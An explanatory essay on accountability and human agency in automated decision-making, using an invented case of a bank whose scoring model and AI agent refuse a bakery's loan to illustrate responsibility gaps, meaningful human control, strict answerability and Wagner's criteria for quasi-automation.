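# Human Agency and Accountability in Automated Decision-Making

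## Accountability, human agency and automated decisions: the basic ideas

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or largely determine a decision that affects someone. Banks use it to approve credit, public bodies to check who qualifies for benefits, and employers to sort job applications. Automation complicates accountability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. People usually hold someone accountable for a decision only if that person could have understood and changed it. Software can make that harder, for instance by deciding faster than anyone can follow or by giving an employee an answer to approve with a click. Some writers think accountability fails when no person has real control over the decision. Others think a company or public body can answer for what its systems do even if no employee could have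 stopped them.

In a 1996 paper, Helen Nissenbaum warned that handing consequential work to computers would erode accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to that paper.

An invented case helps to distinguish the terms. A bakery with six employees asks its bank for a £40,000 loan to buy a second oven, and the bank refuses. The owner has just signed a contract to supply a hotel, and the income would comfortably cover the repayments, but the bank has no record of the contract. She wants to know why the bank turned her down and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

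### Who answers to whom

Much of the academic work on algorithms and accountability takes its definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union. Bovens wanted a way to establish whether European institutions answered to anybody, but the word was too broad for this purpose because people used it for transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government in general. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) is one of many later works on AI that start from this model.

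In the bakery's case, the actor is the bank or someone who works there. The forum might be a court, a financial regulator, an ombudsman or a journalist. Scholars dispute whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Bovens insists that it does, because without that possibility the actor is only passing on information. Consequences can include a fine, a blocked or amended decision, or bad publicity that ends a career. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen, for example, can usually only expose a failing and suggest improvements, and they rely on parliament to apply pressure.

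By this test, a bank that publishes a leaflet on how its lending model works has been transparent, which helps, but it has not yet accounted to anyone because nobody in particular gets to question it. Control is broader than accountability, which Bovens treats as one form of control among several. Orders and financial incentives also steer conduct, but they do not make anyone explain themselves. A manager who can switch off the lending software has power over it, but she may not have to answer to anyone for how she uses that power.

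Bovens's definition does not require that the actor understood the decision or could have changed it, and the actor can be an organisation as well as a person. This is convenient for outsiders, who often cannot tell who inside a large organisation contributed what, because a forum can hold the whole organisation accountable without working that out. It can also start at the top, with a chief executive who takes the blame publicly and questions staff in private. Or it can hold any one member responsible for everything the organisation did, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. He finds it morally far more adequate to judge each person by their own contribution, though this requires the most evidence. In the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), data-protection authorities from around the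 world took the organisational approach, keeping the organisation accountable for the final decision even where an employee reviewed it.

The software itself is poorly suited to be the actor. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although their human-like manner encourages users to treat them as accountable. A chatbot can explain the bakery's refusal, but it cannot face consequences for it, such as losing a job.

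### Responsibility and liability

In everyday English, the meaning of "accountability" overlaps with those of "responsibility" and "liability". The OECD, in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, calls the three terms "closely related yet different". Bovens points out that French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact word for accountability.

Someone is morally responsible for something if they are a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for reasons for it. Causing it is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but they may well not deserve blame for it. Likewise, the clerk who presses the key that sends the bakery's refusal causes the letter to go out, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew and what she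 was free to do. "Responsibility" can also mean a duty to do something in future, as when a bank gives someone the responsibility of checking applications. Yeung (2018), in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, a draft for the Council of Europe, calls this prospective responsibility and calls responsibility for what has already happened historic responsibility.

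Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. It often follows fault, but under strict liability a company can owe compensation even if it took every care. Yeung traces this difference to whose interests moral philosophy and law consider. Moral philosophers have tended to ask whether a person's conduct attracts blame, while legal systems have given more weight to the victim's security and also have to settle real disputes with some finality.

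So the three can apply to different people. Suppose the bank's lending model marks down applicants from certain districts in a way that breaks discrimination law. The bank may owe the bakery's owner compensation. Its chief executive, who never saw the application, may have to explain the model to a regulator. The person who deserves blame may be an analyst who noticed the pattern and kept quiet, or nobody may deserve it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Cooper and colleagues accept that people who did not directly cause a harm may still have to account for it, because they have the money to pay for it, can explain it, or hold a senior post. But they argue that anyone who is to blame for a harm is almost always a proper person to call to account.

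### Human agency

Human agency is a person's real ability to understand a decision, form a judgement on it and change its outcome. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Agency* defines it similarly, as a practical capacity to turn choices into actions that have an effect, and ties it to ordinary things such as decision rights and usable controls. An overseer, the person whose job is to review, correct or stop a system's decisions, can easily have one of these abilities and lack another.

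An overseer needs to know what a decision is based on and where the system tends to go wrong. A bank employee who sees only the word "refuse" lacks this knowledge. To exercise judgement, an overseer also needs other information to compare with the output. Regulators in California made this part of their test for human involvement. According to the National Law Review, companies must train reviewers to interpret the technology's output, and the reviewers must analyse it together with other relevant information.

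Formal power to change the outcome is easy to grant, but sometimes an organisation does not grant even that. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example from British schools. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Supervisor also observes that some employees who have the power to change an output leave it alone because they fear what will happen to them if they override the system and it later proves right.

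### Automated decisions and AI agents

Automated decision-making does not require AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor includes systems that apply fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. It is harder to say how much human involvement makes a decision no longer automated. California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that its output is used to make a decision without human involvement. The Supervisor also treats a process as automated in effect if an employee accepts an output mainly because a system produced it.

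The company that builds a system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it in its own decisions or services is the deployer. The bank is a deployer, and its staff may never have met the people who built its software.

System autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. A credit-scoring model has very little autonomy because it only calculates a score from the figures it is given. An AI agent can have a great deal, because it plans and takes several actions with software tools to reach a goal set by a user. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed exact definition of an AI agent, and works from common features similar to these. In the agents it describes, a language model works out the steps and uses tools to search the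 web, write to a database or make a payment.

The range of actions available to an agent, which IMDA calls its action-space, is separate from its autonomy, or how freely it acts. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) compare an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user. The calculator agent has more autonomy but a smaller action-space. They describe it as having low "agency", a technical term easily confused with human agency. They also argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, since even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action.

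Actions also differ in how easily they can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) contrasts a pending case note, which an official can amend, with a completed filing, which only a formal cancellation or appeal can reverse. A human signature on the filing does not make it easier to reverse.

### A scale of human involvement

VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* describes an earlier ten-level scale that ranks automation by what it leaves to the person. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto an action, and at level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to. IMDA, drawing on Feng and colleagues, uses four levels for AI agents. The bank in the right-hand column is the invented one.

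| IMDA's level | What the person does | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | An officer approves each credit check, each request for documents and the final letter |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | An officer works on the file alongside the agent and signs off before it records a decision |
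| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | The agent settles applications under £50,000 alone, and an officer approves the rest |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, though someone may audit the agent's actions afterwards | An officer reads a sample of closed files each month |

A person who approves each decision belongs in the top row. A person who watches and can step in is harder to place. IMDA mentions the power to intervene at any time under collaboration, but only a possible audit after the fact under observation. Safin and Balta's observer, adapted from Feng and colleagues, monitors the system and can intervene. The difference is considerable for the bakery, because an officer who can stop a letter may save the loan, while one who reads the file a month later can at best apologise and reopen it.

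The table has no row for a person who only sets the rules. The bottom row comes closest, but people set rules at every level, and IMDA covers rule-setting separately, under the instructions an agent receives. An agent with a detailed procedure to follow has little room to decide, while one that must use its own judgement has much more. The head of lending who writes those instructions shapes every decision the agent makes without looking at any of them.

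The scale also measures only how often a person has to act, not whether they understand what they are approving.

### One refusal, three versions

In the simplest version of the bakery's story, a clerk works through a paper checklist. The bank requires two full years of accounts and the bakery has only twenty months, so the clerk refuses the loan. She fully understands the decision and could explain it to the owner in a sentence. She can also listen to the news about the hotel contract and see that it makes the loan safe. But she can change the result only if the bank lets clerks make exceptions. Otherwise, only her manager or whoever wrote the two-year rule could change it, so the clerk's agency may be incomplete even when no software is involved.

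Suppose the bank now uses a model, bought from an outside developer, that rates each application from 0 to 100. The bank refuses anything under 50, and the bakery scores 43. The clerk sees the score on a screen and confirms the refusal. This resembles the top row of IMDA's scale, because no decision goes out until she approves it, and the bank's policy lets her override the score. But the screen does not show her what produced the 43, and the model has no field for a contract that the owner signed last week. To change the result, she would have to doubt the score, find time to ring the owner, and feel safe putting her name to a loan that the model rated a bad risk. The bank's risk manager and the developer each had power over thousands of results without knowing that the bakery existed. The risk manager could have set the cut-off at 40, and the developer could have chosen different data.

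In the last version, the bank gives an AI agent the goal of deciding small-business loan applications according to its lending policy. Within four minutes, the agent fetches the bakery's accounts, looks up the company register, compares the bakery's revenue with that of similar firms, decides that the income is too seasonal and emails the owner a polite refusal. Loans of £50,000 or more still go to an officer, so the arrangement counts as "agent operates, human approves", but the bakery asked for £40,000, so no person approves the refusal.

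No employee could have changed this result while the agent was working, because none was watching. A manager could have changed it beforehand by lowering the limit to £30,000 or requiring a signature on every refusal. Whoever handles the owner's complaint may still be able to reverse it, and a refusal is easier to reverse than a payment. But by then she may have lost the hotel contract because she lacked an oven, and the Global Privacy Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if recourse comes only after a person has felt the effects. The agent could have emailed her to ask whether anything had changed since her last accounts, but whether it would do so depended largely on instructions that someone at the bank had written months before she applied.

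## Why control is treated as a condition of accountability

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the bakery's owner can demand an explanation from the bank even if no one there could have approved her loan. But the definition also includes consequences, and it seems unjust to fine or dismiss someone who could do nothing about the outcome. The case for requiring control is based on this apparent injustice, and its idea of control comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility.

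### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral responsibility depends on whether a person "bears the right relation to her own actions" and their consequences. Philosophers usually divide this relation into two conditions. The control condition requires that she did the thing or brought it about, and was able to govern what she did. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing, or at least should have known. For example, a clerk who never opens the bakery's file cannot excuse herself by saying that she did not know what was in it.

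Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the person must be a moral agent, meaning someone who can respond to moral considerations. Young children are not yet moral agents. An adult who seems to meet every condition may still have a justification or an excuse. If she breaks a promise to help a friend move house because her mother needs urgent care, she has a justification and has done nothing wrong. If she does something wrong under coercion, or in ignorance that was not her fault, she has an excuse and does not deserve blame.

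"Control" in this literature means what John Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control, and several later writers on AI build on their 1998 account. A person has guidance control when her behaviour comes from her own way of making decisions and that way of making decisions responds to reasons, which requires that she can both recognise a moral reason and act on it. A clerk who would override the lending model's score on hearing about the hotel contract responds to reasons. A clerk who sees that the contract matters but cannot bring herself to go against the score recognises the reason without acting on it, and a clerk who would confirm any score neither recognises the reason nor acts on it.

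Guidance control does not require that the person could have changed the result. Philosophers often illustrate this with an example of Harry Frankfurt's, which Kiener retells in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). A neuroscientist stands ready to interfere with someone's brain if that person shows the slightest sign of not performing a certain act. The person performs it for their own reasons, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Kiener thinks the person is responsible for the act, even though it would have happened regardless. Similarly, a clerk at the bank might study the bakery's accounts, weigh the hotel contract and refuse the loan on its merits, unaware that the software would have blocked an approval. She would be responsible for her refusal, but the owner needed someone who could have approved the loan. Human agency is therefore a more demanding standard than guidance control, because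 it includes the ability to change the outcome.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued from six premises that machines that learn can leave nobody with the control that responsibility requires.

1. We can justly hold a person responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
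3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. In a growing number of cases no expert can supervise the machine either, because it has information that the expert lacks, because it works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
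6. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias concluded that moral practice and law must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower learns from traffic in the building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift to learn by trial and error, so it will make some errors. Matthias accepted that some losses were already nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He worried that learning machines would make such cases much more common. Similarly, van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe a paradox of control, in which people adopt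 technology to control their surroundings and end up with new risks that they can hardly control.

The step from the third premise to the fifth is the weakest. It assumes that someone who cannot predict a particular action lacks the kind of control that matters. Matthias himself allowed, in a footnote, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But he dismissed statistical knowledge as no use in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will not fail. He seems to have dismissed it too quickly. The bank cannot foresee that its system will refuse this bakery, but it could discover that the system wrongly refuses, say, one in twenty sound firms with less than two years of accounts. If it goes on using the system, it has made a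 choice about those firms.

The argument also fits some of the bank's systems better than others. If the developer froze the scoring model before selling it, the model does not learn in use, so the third premise fails, although staff may still be unable to work out how a neural network reached a score. The AI agent is a closer match, since Matthias counted software agents among his cases because they act out of their creator's sight and the creator may not hear of a fault until much later.

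Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the same worry to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon committing an atrocity that would normally count as a war crime, and asked who could justly be held responsible. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, the commanding officer ordered its use without choosing its targets, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow added a premise that Matthias did not have, that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical, whereas Matthias, who saw the same gap in responsibility, thought society must learn to live with autonomous machines. Few people would extend Sparrow's premise to lending and say that a bank may refuse loans only if someone deserves blame for every mistaken refusal, so the gap might exist at the bank without a ban following from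 it.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow had identified only one of four responsibility gaps, the culpability gap. It occurs when people do something wrong together and each has a good excuse. A crash involving an automated car might trace back to the driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers, a standards agency and other drivers whose data trained the system, none of whom could have predicted it alone. People in large organisations had excuses like these long before machine learning. Political scientists call this the many hands problem, the difficulty of holding anyone to account for an outcome when many people contributed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can regularly excuse themselves will take less care, that fewer victims will receive compensation, and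 that the public will look for a scapegoat. The scapegoat may be what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

The moral accountability gap concerns ordinary conversation, in which people expect each other to be able to explain their actions, usually with no threat of punishment. A doctor who relies on a deep-learning system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient what led to it, and the bank's clerk may be unable to tell the owner why the bakery scored 43. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value these exchanges partly because people who expect questions think harder about what they are doing.

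A public accountability gap arises when public officials cannot explain a decision to a forum. Caseworkers who met citizens in person once had considerable discretion over benefits and permits. Much of that discretion has moved to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who select the data. Many of them work for private contractors, whom parliaments cannot easily question. The bakery applied to a private bank, but it would have faced this gap if it had applied to a government loan scheme.

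An active responsibility gap exists before anything has gone wrong. The people who build or use a system may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or may be unable or unwilling to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their harmful effects is not her job. They also imagine soldiers who know the law of war but have had too little training to use a new weapon lawfully, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

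A remedy for one of these gaps may do little for the others. Software that explained its scores would help the clerk talk to the owner, but an explanation produced afterwards does not show that anyone could have foreseen the refusal. Blame also does not always depend on an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission, where it unlawfully kills civilians. Nobody may be able to explain why the weapon fired, yet the commander is culpable because he knew that he could not predict it. If they are right, knowing that one cannot predict a system can satisfy the knowledge condition, and Matthias's fifth premise covers far fewer cases than he thought.

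### Tracking and tracing

Their preferred remedy is meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied one by extending Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control to actions that people carry out through machines. They did not think that having a human somewhere in the process was enough. A person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on has a causal effect, but lacks both the information and the options to control anything important.

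They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The system includes the staff and the organisation as well as the software, so the response can come from a person. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may legitimately hold her responsible for the system's behaviour, and be able to live up to that role, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci put it in their later version.

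The bank's refusal to lend to the bakery fails the tracking test. The bank has a good reason to lend to firms that can repay, and the hotel contract directly affects whether the bakery can, but the bank would have refused with or without the contract. This is true of both the software and the paper checklist, unless the bank lets its clerks make exceptions. The scoring model returns 43 either way, but the whole arrangement would track the contract if a clerk phoned the owner and had the power to override the score. It would also track the contract if the AI agent were instructed to ask applicants what had changed since their last accounts.

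It is harder to say whose reasons should count. If the bank wants fewer seasonal businesses among its borrowers, the agent's refusal tracks the bank's reason but not the owner's. Baum and colleagues point out that the original theory left this question open. They also distinguish reasons close to a single action from broader ones, such as a long-term plan or a professional commitment. An agent could handle each file sensibly and still, over a month, turn down nearly every young firm that applied, even though the bank's declared purpose was to support new businesses. An officer who looked at the files one at a time might never notice the pattern.

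Tracing gives different results. The paper checklist passes because the manager who wrote the two-year rule knows what it leaves out and that she answers for it. With the scoring model, the developer's engineers may know that it has no field for a new contract but feel no duty towards a bakery they have never heard of, while the bank's risk manager accepts the duty but doesn't know about the missing field. Tracing then fails because no single person has both the knowledge and the role. The bank could fix this by telling the risk manager about the field. It would then be fair to blame her if she did nothing, but the bakery would still score 43, and only better tracking would have got its owner the oven.

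### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers think the problem of responsibility gaps is imaginary or overstated. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes the milder view that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap need not be a problem. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) say that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either nobody deserves blame for a harm, so no blame is missing, or a designer, engineer, manufacturer or regulator deserves it indirectly.

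In a 2024 paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use two drivers to show how blame depends on control. If a sober, careful driver has an accident because the sun was in her eyes, nobody is to blame. A drunk driver has too little control at the moment of the crash to avoid it, but we blame him because he had enough control earlier, when he decided to drink and drive. With machines, the person indirectly to blame may be far from the scene. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such people enablers, as opposed to the operators who take part in the action itself. If safety officers at a factory neglect to install a safeguard and a machine injures a worker, the operators on duty have an excuse, but the safety officers do not.

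On this view, the bakery's case depends on what the head of lending did months earlier. If she tested the agent thoroughly on firms with short trading histories and it still occasionally rejected a good one, the bakery's owner was unlucky. If she never tested it on such firms, she is indirectly to blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is contradictory. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible. The argument is valid, but it works only against that definition, and they acknowledge that others exist. Someone who worries about gaps may mean only that it would be better if somebody were responsible, for instance because people would then take more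 care, and that wish is not contradictory. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply separately to Sparrow. He observed that a human soldier who did what the weapon did would face a war crimes charge, and concluded that someone ought to face one for the weapon's act. They call this an anthropomorphic mistake. A machine without moral agency is more like a young child than a soldier, they argue, and when a young child causes harm we do not conclude that blame is missing.

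Hindriks and Veluwenkamp do see a problem, which they call a control gap. It arises when a machine has less control over its behaviour than it needs to keep the risk to other people morally acceptable, and the enablers have a duty to close it. This moves the discussion from blame to risk, which engineers and regulators can act on. But it relies on a standard of acceptable risk, and for AI that standard is often missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this objection against Simpson and Müller, who compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge that its builders had made as safe as they reasonably could. Engineers have a settled idea of reasonable care for bridges, but what counts as reasonable care for AI is still disputed, and leaving the decision to technical experts may produce a standard that suits them. The objection also applies to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, because nobody can say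 whether the head of lending is blameless without first deciding how much testing she was obliged to do.

Small faults cause them difficulty too. They reject the fear that companies will use AI as a loophole, arguing that anyone who sets up a system to escape blame is to blame for doing so. That argument covers deliberate schemes, but not a harm that builds up from a dozen lapses by a dozen employees, each too slight to blame anyone for. They can reply that the company itself is to blame, since they generally treat organisations as moral agents, but that reply depends on the disputed claim that companies are moral agents.

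### Answering without fault

Kiener thinks there is too much responsibility. He begins with Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every care. The driver does not deserve blame, but people would be appalled if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened, and Kiener calls his obligation to answer them strict moral answerability. A person has this obligation, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to a harm and already had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, as every driver has a duty to guard against collisions. Unlike strict liability, answerability lets the driver clear himself of blame by showing that he was careful.

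To support this, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after we fail to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had reasons to protect the child, his precautions failed, and the next best thing he can do is answer to the family. If he refuses, he adds disrespect to their loss. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how people react to such cases, but says it is not a conclusive argument.

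AI systems put more people in the driver's position. In Kiener's example, Carol has designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither decision would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. Testers, regulators and safety consultants may have to answer as well. The victim then faces a dilemma, because questioning them all is unrealistic and singling out a few would be arbitrary. One solution is for someone to volunteer. If the bank's head of lending declares that she will answer for every refusal the agent sends, the owner who was refused a loan can go to her without treating her unfairly.

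The argument is most convincing for the driver, whose lorry hit the child. It is less obvious that the parents would feel insulted by silence from the person who tested a sensor two years earlier. Kiener says they would have reason to, but the longer the chain of causes, the more the argument has to rely on the prior duty rather than the feeling of disrespect. The answers may also give little information. Kiener accepts that "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough when everyone knows the driver was not at fault, but the same answer from the bank would not tell the owner whether to apply again.

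Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, apply the idea to AI agents. In their example, the leader of a research group uses an agent to sort her email, draft replies and decline meetings, and it handles dozens of items an hour. Each refusal makes sense by itself, but over a week most of the people the agent turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader did not know about any of these refusals, but she set the agent's priorities and limits beforehand, which Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. A student who lost out can require her to justify those priorities and limits.

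The leader can argue that the priorities were right, which is a justification, or admit that they were wrong but show that she could not reasonably have known, which is an excuse. She can also deny that the agent caused the harm, or say that preventing it was never part of her role. The question of blame arises only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The student still has a right to an answer even if the leader cannot reconstruct how the agent weighed each request.

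The philosopher David Shoemaker's work contains a serious objection. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that they need an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they are doing. If the leader's instructions were faultless and the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such opportunity and has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm, and that taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against it. This is a good reply, but it makes strict answerability depend on control after all, exercised in advance and over a type of harm, so strict answerability is less of a rival to the control condition than it first appears.

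According to Baum and colleagues, if the leader set reasonable priorities and checked the results, she owes an answer but deserves no blame. If she was careless, she deserves blame in the ordinary way. If she did her part and the agent failed to follow her instructions, the company that supplied it must answer. Sometimes she and the company must both answer in full. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. Their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it does not yet extend to shared oversight or to an institution acting as supervisor. The bakery's case involves both, so their theory applies far better to the head of lending than to the bank.

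### Where the disagreement lies

These writers disagree mainly about when a person must have control and how closely that control must relate to the harm. Matthias and Sparrow require control over the particular act, which someone might have by directing the machine or by being able to predict what it will do. For Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, control over the design and deployment is enough if the person knew or should have known of the risk. Kiener and his co-authors require even less: a role that carries a duty to prevent such harms, some contribution to the harm, and an earlier chance to take precautions. Bovens's definition does not require control.

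The differences are clearer in the case of a new head of lending who started on Monday, before the agent refused the bakery on Wednesday. She did not choose the agent, write its instructions or test it. She had no control over the refusal and hardly any over the deployment, so it would be hard to blame her, even indirectly. Kiener's condition does not clearly cover her either, because she contributed almost nothing to the harm, although he notes that people who drop the causal requirement could include her. Yet if a regulator calls on Thursday, she is the obvious person to answer on the bank's behalf, and being new to the job would be a poor reason for her not to reply, even though it is a reason not to blame her.

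People can therefore agree that the new head of lending should speak to the regulator and still disagree about whether she is responsible. Their view of her responsibility depends largely on what they want accountability to achieve.

Fair blame has the strictest requirements. The person blamed must herself have had control and knowledge, though she may have had them months before the harm. Holding a job title is not enough, and Kiener and his co-authors do not claim otherwise, since they leave the question of blame open until the person has given her answer. The clerk who sees only a score of 43 will usually not meet these requirements, but a risk manager who knew of the missing field and ignored it will.

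Deterrence works by influencing people who can change what happens next. Disciplining the clerk will not improve a model she cannot alter, and it may teach her to avoid putting her name to anything. Pressure is more likely to work on the people who choose the system, write its instructions and set its testing budget. They need control over the deployment, but need not have known about the bakery. Even so, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may just pay its fines, and that public shaming or political pressure sometimes works better.

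To get an explanation, the bakery's owner needs someone with a duty to reply and access to the facts. The new head of lending could read the agent's records and report that the agent had judged the bakery's income too seasonal, even though she had no control over that judgement. Justifying the decision differs from reporting how it was made. Kiener distinguishes a person who answers for her conduct from an eyewitness who reports what happened. Only someone who helped to choose the lending policy can give her own reasons for choosing it, but the new head can defend the policy if she agrees with it or change it if she does not.

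The requirements for redress depend on what the owner asks for. If she wants compensation, she needs only someone with a duty to pay and the money to do so. That could be the bank, even if none of its staff had any control over the refusal. If she still wants the loan, she needs an employee who has the authority to reverse the decision now, regardless of what control anyone had when the agent made it.

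## What counts as meaningful human involvement in a decision

The policy of the bank that refused the bakery lets the clerk who confirms the scores override the model and reverse a refusal, but it is harder to establish whether she could do so in practice. This matters legally because several laws protect people from decisions that software makes alone, and they stop applying once a person takes a real part. Regulators call this meaningful human involvement, which means that the person has the time, knowledge and authority to change the decision.

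### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, used the term quasi-automation for a process in which a person formally decides but only rubber-stamps the system's output. His three cases were drivers of partly self-driving cars, police officers who search airline passengers, and contractors who moderated content for Facebook. The drivers typically need about ten seconds to regain even basic control of the car.

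Some European police forces run software on passenger name records, the booking details that airlines hold, and add social media data bought from private companies. The software estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to some group of criminals. The police set a probability threshold, and border officers search the passengers who exceed it. An officer may in theory let a flagged passenger go, but Wagner thinks this hardly ever happens, partly for lack of time. According to Frontex, the EU's border agency, border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Wagner also points out that each search tests a police theory about what criminals' data looks like. Even a search that finds nothing is a useful result, so an officer who skipped one on a hunch would spoil the test.

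Some of the police can add a variable to the system, such as whether the passenger paid for the ticket in cash, and see whether more smugglers are caught. But this only changes later searches, and the officer at the border still has to carry out today's searches.

Wagner's evidence here is fairly thin. The 12-second figure is for border checks in general, and he infers that officers would not get much longer to assess a computer's suggestion. He gives a believable account of why an officer would comply, but his claim that officers follow every suggestion rests largely on conversations with people who know the field. He has no count of how many suggestions officers ignored.

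The moderators' case is better documented. Contractors in places such as the Philippines handled thousands of items a day for a few dollars an hour. Even 2,000 items in an eight-hour shift would leave about 14 seconds for each. An algorithm chose which complaints reached them, based on the number and subject of the complaints, how urgent Facebook considered the matter, whether the press had noticed, and whether the complaint came from someone like a judge. Another algorithm then checked the moderators' answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook kept them partly to suggest that people were in charge. He also allows a more mundane explanation, that software could not yet do the work. If so, the company needed the moderators' work, although they had little say over what stayed on the site.

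Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation.

1. The less time a person has for each task, the more likely it is that she is only a rubber stamp.
2. The same is true the less qualified she is for the task.
3. The more legal liability she bears if something goes wrong, the more likely it is that the organisation put her there to bear it.
4. Psychological and other support, which people need for work that is disturbing or demands long concentration, counts against quasi-automation.
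5. The more she has to adapt to the system, instead of the system adapting to her, the more automated the process is.
6. She needs all the information relevant to a correct decision.
7. She needs the authority to change the decision, and she should actually use it on a regular basis.

Unlike the other features, liability concerns the organisation's motives, not what the person can do. It is a warning sign only when the person lacks control, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. A surgeon, for example, bears heavy liability but also has a great deal of control. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) includes among the common arguments for human oversight that it provides a person who can be held legally liable, since an AI system cannot be. That argument supports having an overseer, but an organisation could satisfy it with someone who has no control at all.

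The last criterion also needs care, because an override rate means little until someone compares it with the model's error rate. A clerk who overrides one score in 500 looks like a rubber stamp, but if the model is wrong only once in 500 cases, she may be catching every error. Wagner does not set a threshold for any of the criteria or say how to weigh them against each other, so the criteria work much better for extreme cases than for those in between.

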